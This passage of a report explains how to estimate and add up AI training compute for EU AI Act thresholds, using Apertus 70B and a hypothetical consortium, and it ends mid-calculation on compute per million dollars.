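The assumed utilisation can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. At 30% utilisation, the total is 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below it.

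If the other three inputs are exact, a developer who assumes 40% utilisation stays within the 30% margin as long as the true figure is between 28% and 52%. That covers Epoch AI's typical range but not the wider one. No single guess can cover everything from 20% to 60%, so an institute with unusual software or an old network should measure its own utilisation.

To measure model FLOP utilisation, the developer records how many tokens each chip processes per second, multiplies by the number of operations per token, and divides by the chip's peak speed. The "GPU utilisation" on many monitoring screens is a different figure, the share of time the chip was doing anything. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still reach only a third of its peak speed. In that case, using 95% as the utilisation would almost triple the compute estimate.

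A direct count of the chip's operations can also be too high. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and recalculates them later. The Commission says developers need not count this recomputation. If the software repeats the whole forward pass (the stage in which data moves through the network to produce an output), the chip performs about a third more operations than the developer has to report.

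### From parameters and tokens

For most language models, the architecture-based formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the number of operations each parameter requires per token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, it calculates how to change the parameter and how much of the error to pass back to earlier layers. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six.

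Fine-tuning can require fewer operations per token. Some teams freeze most of a model's parameters and adjust only a small part of them, which is common in academic work. The chip still has to pass the error back through each frozen parameter but doesn't have to calculate how to change it, so the count for that parameter falls from six operations per token to four. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 99% of its parameters frozen, each token takes about 2.8 × 10^11 operations instead of 4.2 × 10^11.

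D counts every token each time the model processes it, so it can be much larger than the dataset. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a language model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens, repeated 164 times. The model therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, and its training compute was about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the dataset's size as D would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which looks like an ordinary academic project. Researchers working in languages with little written text may repeat their data many times, so dataset size alone can be a poor guide to their training compute.

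For a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters in P. Such a model contains many subnetworks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the parameters in the other experts are not used for that token. Suppose an institute trains a model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token, on 10 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10^25, and the institute would wrongly conclude that it had crossed the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token.

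The parameter count can greatly understate the compute used by image models, because many of them apply the same small set of parameters at every position in a picture. A filter with nine parameters that moves across a picture of a million pixels uses each parameter about a million times. Sevilla and colleagues handle this by counting connections (every place where a parameter is applied to an input) instead of parameters. Software profilers can also count the operations automatically.

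### When long inputs break the formula

Language models compare each token with the other tokens in the same passage, a step called attention. The simple formula leaves out the compute used for these comparisons, which grows with the length of the passage. This hardly matters for short passages. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on passages of 131,000. Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count. They recommend the simple formula for most cases and a detailed one if training moves mainly to passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

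The error can be large well before that point. The *Apertus* developers published the script they used to count operations. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it attributes about 7% of operations to attention with passages of 4,096 tokens, the length used for the main run. The developers later extended the limit to 65,536 tokens, and at that length the script counts more than twice as many operations per token as the simple formula. The true gap is probably smaller, because the script counts every pair of tokens in a passage and efficient software can skip some of them.

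The Commission's test for whether the simple formula applies seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, which is true of almost every language model. Apertus 70B would pass at 65,536 tokens, since 70 billion is far more than 5,461, even though the formula could miss over half the work. The Commission probably meant the width of the model, the number of values that represent each token inside the network. Apertus 70B has a width of 8,192, which is 24 times a twelfth of the input length at 4,096 tokens but only 1.5 times at 65,536. If the test uses width, the formula works for the main run but not for the longest passages, which agrees with the script.

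### Apertus 70B both ways

For Apertus 70B and its 15 trillion training tokens, the simple formula gives:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The developers' detailed count is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7% more, and almost all of the difference is attention.

The hardware-based estimate starts from the roughly 6 million GPU-hours, or 2.16 × 10^10 chip-seconds, that the run used on Alps, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's machine. The chips are Nvidia GH200 modules, whose GPU belongs to the same generation as the H100. At full speed, which the Commission puts at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the H100, the chips could have performed 2.14 × 10^25 operations. Dividing the detailed count by this figure gives an implied utilisation of 32%.

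That is plausible, since it is within both published ranges and close to the 30% that Sevilla and colleagues suggest for language models. A result of 5% would have suggested that the developers had left out some of the training or counted hours from other jobs, while 90% would have suggested missing hours, because large runs don't get that close to peak speed.

The *Apertus* report also gives the training speed, which helps to check this estimate. With 4,096 GPUs running, each processed 723 tokens per second. At about 4.5 × 10^11 operations per token, that is 3.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s per GPU, or 33% of peak. At this speed, 15 trillion tokens would take about 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the 6 million reported.

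Someone who knew the GPU-hours but nothing about the model would have to assume a utilisation. The table shows how much the compute estimate depends on that assumption.

| Method | Inputs | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Detailed count | The same, plus attention and smaller operations | 6.74 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, 30% utilisation | 6 million GPU-hours | 6.4 × 10^24 |
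| Hardware, 40% utilisation | 6 million GPU-hours | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, 50% utilisation | 6 million GPU-hours | 1.07 × 10^25 |

The last row uses the utilisation from the Commission's worked examples and puts Apertus above the systemic-risk threshold, although the model's training compute is about a third below it. For a public model with a known size and dataset, the architecture-based estimate is clearly better.

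The run also shows why changes in the number of chips matter. The team started with 2,048 GPUs and doubled the number after 4.4 trillion tokens. If each chip had processed 723 tokens per second throughout, the first period would have lasted 34 days and the second 41, using 5.8 million GPU-hours in total. Multiplying all 76 days by 4,096 GPUs would give almost 7.5 million GPU-hours, an overestimate of 29%, which alone would take up nearly all of the Commission's margin.

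Estimates made before training can also be wrong because the plan can change. The Apertus team originally planned to train on 9 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger model. Extending the run to 15 trillion tokens increased the total by two thirds. Both totals are well below 10^25 FLOP, but a similar extension to a run planned at 7 × 10^24 FLOP would take it over that threshold.

The two methods are not fully independent, because developers normally calculate utilisation from tokens per second and operations per token, and operations per token come from the size of the model. If an institute puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and the result is the architecture-based estimate again. The 32% for Apertus therefore shows that the published figures are consistent, but it doesn't independently confirm the estimate. An analyst can get a more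 independent check by using the hours from the host's records and a utilisation from similar runs on similar machines.

### Reading the records of a shared machine

A scheduler is the program that decides which jobs run on a shared computer and when. Its log typically lists each job's name, user, project, number of nodes, and start and end times. These entries show how many chips a job held and for how long, but not how fast the chips computed. The recorded time includes periods when the chips were waiting, loading data or recovering from a crash.

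On Alps, 4,096 GPUs at full speed would have processed 15 trillion tokens in 59 days, but the developers estimated 90 days for a stable system with overheads. If an analyst found 90 days of reserved time in the log, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, and multiplied it by the 3.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s per GPU that the developers measured during training, the result would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 50% too high, and it would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The correct utilisation for reserved time would be about 21%.

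Company figures can be misleading here, because a scientific computer that is new to this kind of work will probably lose more time than a company's dedicated cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3, a GPU failed about every three hours, but these failures reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%, according to Erben and colleagues. The Apertus runs were the largest job Alps had ever handled, and engineers dealt with slow file storage, a faulty GPU driver and an operating system bug that crashed whole nodes.

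The log may also show more nodes than the run used. The Swiss centre set aside extra nodes for large jobs so that a replacement was ready when one failed. The Apertus run used at most 1,024 of the about 1,500 nodes in its section of Alps, so counting the whole section would overestimate the number of chips by almost half.

Confusing **node-hours** with GPU-hours causes larger errors. Each node on Alps has four GPUs, so 6 million GPU-hours equal 1.5 million node-hours. An analyst who mistook the node-hours for GPU-hours would estimate 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the true figure. One who multiplied a figure already in GPU-hours by four would get 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The correct total is between the two EU thresholds. The first mistake would not change the model's legal category, but the second would add the systemic-risk duties.

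Some chips appear in the records as two devices. The Frontier supercomputer in the United States and LUMI in Finland use AMD's MI250X, which contains two processors in one package, and each processor is listed as a separate GPU. The published peak speed is for the whole package, so multiplying it by the number of listed devices doubles the estimate. The analyst has to halve either the device count or the peak speed.

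A long run rarely appears as a single job. Alps allowed large jobs to run for up to 48 hours, so a 90-day run needed at least 45 jobs. Each Apertus job queued the next one, and the scheduler allowed only one job with the same name and user to run at a time. An analyst could find the whole run by searching for that name. If a team changes the name after a crash or lets several people submit jobs, the run is harder to reconstruct, and the analyst can easily miss part of it.

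Restarts also create repeated work. The Apertus team saved the model's state every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale, so after a crash the machine repeated up to 24 minutes of training. The scheduler log includes both attempts, but the 15 trillion tokens include only the successful one. A crash every four hours, for example, would add about 5% to the hardware-based estimate. The log would also include longer stretches that the team abandoned, such as the 300 billion tokens of the 8-bit test.

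An allocation is an even less reliable guide than a log, because one project may use it for many things. Besides Apertus 70B, the Apertus team trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which needed about 600,000 GPU-hours at its normal speed, and tested its methods on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. If a project had an allocation of 10 million GPU-hours and used 6 million of them for its largest model, an analyst who assumed that this model had used the whole allocation, at the average speed of Apertus 70B, would estimate 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate would be above the EU threshold even though the model's actual training compute was below it.

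In other fields, the same allocation may cover both simulation and training. A climate group might run a conventional weather model on GPUs for months and then train a neural network on its output. The simulation isn't training, but it can't be told apart from training in the scheduler log unless the group used separate project codes or clear job names. Job size helps a little, since large simulations often need hundreds of nodes and small language models rarely do. An institute that expects to approach a threshold should give its training run a separate project code from the start, because reconstructing the split a year later would depend on the memory of whoever submitted the jobs.

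### How closely the estimates should agree

When developers publish enough information to use both methods, the results are usually close. Erben and colleagues compared the methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* for the finding that the two methods generally agree to within a factor of 2, even when some inputs are guesses. The developers of these models chose to publish details, so the methods may agree less closely for institutes that keep poor records.

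A factor of 2 also fits the Commission's 30% margin. If two estimates cover the same work and the true figure is within 30% of each, the larger estimate can be at most 1.86 times the smaller. If the ratio is higher, at least one estimate is outside the margin.

A wider gap between the two estimates is often due to an honest mistake, and the size of the gap can help identify which one. A hardware-based estimate that is a quarter of the parameter-based one suggests that node-hours were confused with GPU-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node. If it is twice as large, a chip may have been listed twice or the wrong number format used. If it is about three times as large, the analyst may have used the share of time the chips were busy as the utilisation. For a mixture-of-experts model, a gap of a factor of 10 or more may mean that the analyst counted all the parameters instead of only those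 active for each token.

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence that the provider hasn't complied. This is reasonably cautious as a standard for accusing a provider, but too lenient for deciding when to ask questions. Suppose a laboratory uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP but reports a model size and dataset that imply 8 × 10^24. The gap is only a factor of 5, yet the true figure is four times the EU threshold and the implied one is below it. A regulator would do better to ask for the inputs whenever the gap exceeds a factor of 2, which would also catch most mistakes with units.

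Comparing the estimates can't expose a developer who falsifies both, because someone who supplies the GPU-hours, the parameter count and the number of tokens can choose figures that agree. Extra figures from the same source don't help. The Apertus developers estimate that the computing for their main run used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which agrees well with 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. But they calculated it from those same 90 days and an assumed 560 watts per chip, so it isn't independent evidence, as a reading from an electricity meter would be. False reporting is harder at shared facilities, because the host keeps the scheduler log and the developer keeps the details of the model, and the two sets of records would have to agree.

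### Which method to prefer

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works the same way whatever training technique the developer uses, and reveals less about the model's design and data. A cloud company can also confirm the number of chips and hours without seeing the model. However, the method can't separate different activities on the same chips, so it works badly if the law counts only some of them. It also misses any work on machines that the developer doesn't control.

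These reasons apply less strongly to an institute that publishes its models. It has no design to protect, and the parameter and token counts give a more precise answer than an assumed utilisation. The architecture-based estimate should come first there, with the scheduler log as a check. The hardware-based method is better when training involves steps that the simple formula doesn't describe, or when the developer won't disclose the model's size.

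In an annex, the same study instead recommends calculating both estimates and taking their harmonic mean, a type of average that is closer to the smaller number. This makes no practical difference for Apertus, because its two estimates are close. For estimates of 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the harmonic mean is 8 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.25 × 10^25, above it. Averaging two figures that far apart would hide a discrepancy that needs explaining, and would reward a developer for submitting one very low estimate.

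With a 30% margin, a run reported at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP or more could have passed the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. An institute with an estimate in this range should replace its assumptions with measurements, starting with utilisation. Apertus 70B is below the range, since adding 30% to its detailed count gives 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still under the threshold. However, that count covers only the main pre-training run, and the threshold applies to cumulative training compute.

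## Adding up stages, sites and earlier models

Apertus 70B would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if its later training stages added about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half the compute of its main pre-training run. Fine-tuning rarely uses that much. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. They also cite an estimate that about 20% of the total training compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was used after pre-training. At that share, the total for Apertus would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold. The other stages matter more if a model's pre-training compute is closer to the threshold, if its developer generates much of the training data with other models, or if several institutes train it in turn.

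### What belongs in the total

For the 10^23 criterion, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's weights. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative training compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that another model produces) can therefore count toward the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 criterion.

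Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of activities whose compute counts. The Commission's guidelines add detail, and Erben and colleagues' advice differs from those guidelines in several places, most of all on private synthetic data and on models built from several existing ones.

| Activity | European Commission, for 10^25 | Erben and colleagues |
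|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | In | In |
| Generating private synthetic data | In, with discarded samples | Out, if other developers could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Out | Out |
| Evaluations and safety testing | Out | Out |
| Failed experiments | Out | Out |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Out | Out |
| Training a reward model | Out | Out, unless it and the main model train each other |
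| Merging the weights of several models | Sum | Sum, with any shared base counted once |
| Starting a new model from several existing ones | Sum | Largest one only |

An analyst can settle many cases by tracing the final weights back through the model's checkpoints, or saved copies. Training along that line counts, whichever machine performed it. Abandoned branches don't count, and neither do the small models on which the Apertus team tested its methods, because those models contributed only lessons for the researchers. The compute for a test model would count, however, if a team carried that model's weights into its main run.

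The total excludes compute used for evaluations only if they are purely diagnostic. If a team attacks its own model to find harmful answers and then trains the model on corrected versions, the testing has produced training data, so the compute used to generate those answers probably belongs in the total.

Reinforcement learning combines training with data generation. The model generates many answers, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the software adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The Commission excludes the compute for training the reward model. It doesn't exclude generating or scoring the answers, so both count under the general rule. Erben and colleagues reach the same result by asking whether a computation creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

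One example is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the weight updates would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

### Synthetic data

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, which can add a lot to the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If an institute keeps one token in ten, each kept token takes 8 × 10^12 FLOP to produce, about 19 times the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on it. Producing half a trillion kept tokens, a thirtieth of the number Apertus was trained on, would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

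Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, because such data, like any other dataset, keeps its value after the run ends. They add that the compute needed for a sample depends on how many others the developer rejected, and that outsiders may be unable to reconstruct it. UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. They also want a company that generates its own data to have the same compute total as one that buys it. They acknowledge that recital 111 favours counting synthetic data generation.

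The Commission could hardly exclude synthetic data generation when the recital names it, and because every sample counts, rejected samples do too. Bought data is still a problem. If it is private, the compute used to generate it counts, but the buyer may not know which model the seller used or how much data the seller discarded. Unless the institute made the purchase conditional on the seller disclosing this information, it can only estimate the compute and document the estimate.

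The exception for public synthetic data exists because nobody can reliably tell it apart from other public text. The Commission doesn't limit the exception to data that somebody else generated. Read literally, it lets an institute publish its own synthetic dataset and leave out the compute used to generate it, while a company that keeps an identical dataset private has to count that compute. This rewards openness, but the difference is unrelated to what either model can do. The guidelines don't specify when the data has to become public, or whether publishing only the samples kept for training is enough, so an institute that relies on the exception should publish the whole set before training starts.

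Treating discarded samples differently from failed experiments can also give a developer near the threshold a reason to throw away usable data. If a team generates a trillion tokens and keeps only the best 1%, all the compute used to generate the trillion tokens counts, but none of it counts if the team dislikes the result and deletes everything.

### Distillation and merged models

Leaving out the parent model in distillation excludes only the compute used to train it. The developer still has to run the parent to produce material for the smaller student model. If that material is private text, it is synthetic data, and the compute used to generate it counts. Some parents instead supply probabilities for each possible next token. The guidelines don't cover this case, but the general rule suggests including the compute, and Erben and colleagues include it when the output is specific to the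 model being trained. Running a parent with 400 billion parameters takes about 17 times as many operations per token as training a student with 8 billion.

The exclusion leaves a gap for research laboratories. A laboratory could train a parent model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it for research, and release a student model whose own total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The parent isn't on the market and its training doesn't count towards the student's total, so neither model requires a notification. The Commission could still designate the student if its capabilities justified that.

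There are good reasons not to add the parent model's full compute to the student's total. A student usually has only part of its parent's ability, and many developers distil models whose training compute they can't find out. But a laboratory that trained both models knows the parent's compute, so the Commission could reasonably ask for that figure in the notice without adding it to the total.

Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. The Commission includes the compute that went into all the combined weights. Suppose a team trains a base model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with 10^24 each, and averages them. The total is 6 × 10^24, because the base training happened only once. Adding the full history of each version would count the base training twice and give 10^25. If a team averages checkpoints from a single run, the total hardly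 changes.

The disagreement is sharper when a developer builds a new model from several finished ones. Erben and colleagues imagine ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, combined as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The sum is 10^26, but they would count only the largest, 10^25, because the combined model mostly draws on abilities the ten already have. They concede that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and that regulators might then have to use the sum. They knew of no evidence that this would become common.

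The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce pre-existing weights, so a combined model's total is the sum of the compute used for all its parts. This total can overstate the model's capabilities, but the method is harder to exploit. A developer with a large total and an ordinary model can still argue in its notice that the model isn't among the most advanced.

### Continuing an existing model

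If an institute continues training its own model, the added compute counts toward the same total. Under the European Commission's April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a developer's own later training could create a distinct model if it used more than a third of the relevant threshold. The final one-third rule applies only to other organisations that modify a model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick.

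In its final guidelines, the Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model, even after release. An institute that trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 1.2 × 10^24 every year would cross 10^25 in the third year. It shouldn't rely on the objection that recital 111 mentions only work done before deployment, because the Commission tells developers to monitor compute throughout a model's life. A new pre-training run would start a new count.

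The one-third limit applies to institutes that continue training somebody else's model. The Commission set it as a ratio because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed amount of compute would be a stricter limit for large models. A modifier that exceeds a third normally becomes the provider of the modified model, but its documentation covers only its own changes, such as the new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties for the modified version.

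Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's compute. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 405B model on Llama 3.1 405B, for which a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. One stage trained the model to make good answers more likely than bad ones. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, based on 150 million tokens, 405 billion parameters and eight operations per parameter per token (six for training and two for running a fixed reference copy of the model). The average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The institute could repeat the stage about 25,000 times before reaching a third, so a small amount of compute can visibly improve a model without triggering the rule.

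A modifier that doesn't know the original figure should try to estimate it, which is easy when the developer has published the model's size and number of training tokens. The Commission substitutes a third of the relevant EU threshold only if the modifier can't make an estimate.

The substitute can be far stricter than the normal rule. For a model like Apertus 70B, it would lower the limit from 2.2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 80 billion tokens of further training. A university could become a provider simply because the original developer kept its compute secret, so the university should ask for the figure before it starts training.

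### A consortium with five records

Suppose a consortium of several institutes trains a dense language model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. It has two annual allocations on national machine A and one on machine B in another country. One partner uses donated cloud credits to generate 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text with a 400-billion-parameter model. The partner keeps the best 500 billion, which are included in the 12 trillion. A university later trains the finished model on another 3 trillion tokens. The table uses six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each generated token.

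| Record | Work | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A, first allocation | Training on 4 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Machine A, second allocation | Training on 3.5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Machine B, one allocation | Training on 4.5 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Partner's cloud account | Generating 2 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| University's cluster | Training on 3 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^24 |
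| **Total** | | **1.06 × 10^25** |

The largest record is just over a quarter of the threshold, but the five records together exceed it. If each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and averaged 40% utilisation, they would total about 7.4 million GPU-hours, less than the Swiss centre gave the Apertus project. Real consortia can have a similar structure. OpenEuroLLM, for example, brings together universities, companies and computing centres from several European countries to build open language models.

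The total of 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP assumes that the synthetic data stays private and that the university works on the consortium's behalf. If the partners planned all five parts from the start and intended to release the model in the EU, they should notify the Commission before pre-training. If they decided on the university's stage later, their expected total would at first be 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The two weeks to notify would then start when they knew the extra training would take the model over the threshold, which could be the day the university received its machine time.

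Several of the disputed rules change the result:

| Change to the example | Total (FLOP) | Notification? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Count only the synthetic samples that the partner kept | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Leave out synthetic data, as Erben and colleagues advise | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| The university acts independently | 8.8 × 10^24 for the consortium | No |
| Machines A and B train separate models, and only the larger counts | 7.9 × 10^24 | No |

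The partner could also reach the total of 9.0 × 10^24 under the Commission's own rules by publishing the synthetic dataset. Erben and colleagues further propose letting developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks for it. This would have much the same effect here, because synthetic data is 15% of the total. They argue that small omissions hardly matter because thresholds distinguish models that differ by a factor of ten. That is true of most models, but a small omission can move a model from just above the threshold to below it.

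The last row of the table describes a different project. Machine A trains one model with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, machine B trains another with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the consortium builds a mixture-of-experts model from both. If the university's later training uses the same compute as before, the Commission's sum is still 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting only the larger starting model lowers that sum by 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

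The case of the independent university shows a weakness in the one-third rule. The consortium used 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train the weights, so a third is 2.4 × 10^24. The university adds 1.8 × 10^24, which is below that threshold, so it normally doesn't become the provider. The consortium is responsible for its own 8.8 × 10^24 but not for later training by others. Nobody has to notify, even though the final weights took more than 10^25 FLOP to produce.

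If the university trained on 4.5 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion, it would add 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and become the provider. Its model's total would include the compute used to produce the weights it started from, bringing it to 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, and the university would have to notify. Independent institutes that each added a quarter in turn could train a model much further without any of them reaching a third.

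The Commission can still act in such a case. The one-third rule is only an indicator of whether a modification has significantly changed the model, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk. It would first have to learn about the chain. It would also ask whether the university was really independent, and could find important evidence in who controlled the weights during the extra training. Which member is responsible for the consortium's own total is a separate question.

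### Ordinary fragmentation and deliberate splitting

Most training runs are divided for practical reasons, not to evade the rules. Public computing centres often grant time for a limited period, so a project that outlasts its grant needs another one or has to move to a different machine. Queue limits, such as the 48-hour limit on Alps, divide the records further. The legal total stays the same because the EU threshold applies to the model, not the allocation.

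A developer might deliberately split a run to conceal part of it, for example by putting a stage under an unrelated project name and leaving it out of the estimate. If the model is on the EU market and the true total is above 10^25, this breaks the duty to notify. A developer might instead arrange the work so that less of it counts, by publishing its synthetic data or letting an independent institute do the last stage. That may be lawful if the arrangement is genuine, but it isn't genuine if the supposedly independent institute follows the first developer's instructions and returns the weights to it.

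Honest and dishonest runs usually look the same in scheduler logs, because both appear as a series of jobs under several accounts. The best evidence is a dated plan for the whole run and a log of its checkpoints. The plan should state the intended number of tokens, the expected compute for each stage, and which grants the team had won and which it still needed. The Commission already expects developers to estimate cumulative compute before pre-training, so a large project should have most of this information.

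The checkpoint log should record each job's starting checkpoint, how many tokens the model had processed by then, the machine and project account used, and the checkpoint the job saved. In the example, machine B's first job should start from machine A's last checkpoint, at 7.5 trillion tokens. If it starts at 7.2 trillion, the team has repeated 300 billion tokens. The hardware records include both attempts, but only the second contributed to the final weights. If machine B starts at 8.5 trillion, the records for a trillion tokens of training are missing.

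If a project was split into stages for ordinary reasons, its checkpoint log should be continuous, and the breaks between stages should match the end of a grant or the limits of a queue. There is more reason to suspect deliberate splitting if a stage stops just below a threshold, the same people continue it under another institute's name, and the original plan already included both stages. Stopping near the threshold isn't enough on its own, since a grant can run out there by chance. A missing plan is weak evidence against a small academic team, but it is harder to excuse in a project that uses millions of GPU-hours.

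Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of the machines allocated to each training phase, the measured utilisation, the duration, the model's design and the method of estimation. Those records support the compute estimate for each phase but wouldn't necessarily show that two phases belong to the same model. Adding checkpoint identifiers would link the phases with little extra work. The cloud account also needs an entry for the synthetic data, because generating it leaves no checkpoint. The partner should record the model it used and the total number of tokens it generated, including those it deleted.

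Poor records have been more costly since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even an institute with a small budget could face a large penalty. Each computing centre in a consortium can confirm its own part of the run. Before the first job starts, the partners should choose one person to keep the plan, the checkpoint log and the running total.

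## Identifying the developer, the host and the payer

The consortium in the last example trained its model on machines that four organisations operate: two national computing centres, a cloud company and a university. Because the training used a total of 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, the model's provider has to send a single notice to the European Commission. An organisation doesn't become the provider just by running a machine, owning the chips or paying for computing time. An analyst has to establish what each organisation did, and a project's public name can be misleading. For example, the US Department of Energy has announced a model under its own programme, but a private company will train it and has to find the computing power.

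### Six facts to record

It helps to record six facts separately, with dates, because the answers can change during a project.

| Question | Where to look | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the machine? | Scheduler log, user agreement | Naming the body that hosts the project's website |
| Who owns it? | Purchase or lease contract | Assuming that the owner of the building owns the chips |
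| Who paid for the time? | Invoice, allocation letter, donation agreement | Counting only cash |
| Who directed the training? | Training plan, minutes of decisions | Naming whoever submitted the jobs |
| Who controls the weights? | List of people with access to the checkpoints | Assuming that the storage operator controls them |
| Who may use the model commercially? | Grant terms, licence, partnership contract | Assuming that public money gives the public rights |

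The strongest evidence of who developed a model is who directed its training and who controls its weights. Directing a run means deciding what to build, what data to use and when to stop. If a computing centre's staff submit jobs and repair crashes for a visiting team but make none of those decisions, the centre is only the host. A company that pays for a university's run and must approve each stage may have directed it, even if none of its employees wrote any code.

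Whoever controls a model's weights can copy, change, publish or delete them. The European Commission calls this control an important factor in deciding who modified a model, and gives the example of fine-tuning through an API, an online connection that lets customers use a model without receiving a copy. If a university team fine-tunes a company's model this way, the team chooses the data and pays the bill, but the company keeps the weights. The company may then count as the modifier, in which case the compute would belong in its total.

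Ownership of the machine rarely determines who the developer is, but it helps an analyst identify who else might hold records. Commercial rights matter mainly for the exemptions, because the EU excludes models used solely for scientific research and New York exempts universities only for academic research.

The analyst can then identify the provider, which the EU AI Act defines as the body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If a health ministry commissions a language model from a university and publishes it under the ministry's name, the ministry is the provider, even if it owns no chips and did not train the model. If the university publishes the model under its own name instead, the university is the provider.

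Whose name is on the release matters less under US state law, because a company that commissions a frontier model could count as a developer alongside the university that trains it.

### Who is responsible in a consortium

When a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. The Commission decides case by case, though, and the provider may instead be the consortium itself. Either way, the provider is responsible for the model's total training compute, so the partners can't avoid the threshold by each reporting only their own part.

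The rule gives the Commission one organisation to contact, but it works badly if the coordinator only handles paperwork. For example, a university might manage the consortium's grants while a research institute plans the training, holds the checkpoints and uploads the finished model under its own name. The institute then fits the Act's definition better than the university, because it developed the model and placed it on the market. If the release instead carries the consortium's name and a committee of all partners approved each stage, the coordinator is the more natural choice.

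A consortium that is a legal entity could itself send the notice and pay a fine. A loose collaboration is a poor candidate for provider because it may have no money of its own. The partners can prevent most disputes by naming the provider in their agreement before training starts and giving it access to everybody's compute records, which it needs to estimate the total training compute. The Commission need not accept their choice of provider.

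The American state laws have no similar rule about coordinators, so if two or three partners each trained the model or initiated its training, all of them might count as developers.

### What a million dollars buys

Funders often publish how much money they gave, while few publish how many operations it bought. An analyst can convert one into the other by assuming a price. Suppose an hour on an H100 costs $2. One million dollars then buys 500,000 hours, or 1.8 × 10^9 seconds. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed and 40% utilisation, the result is:

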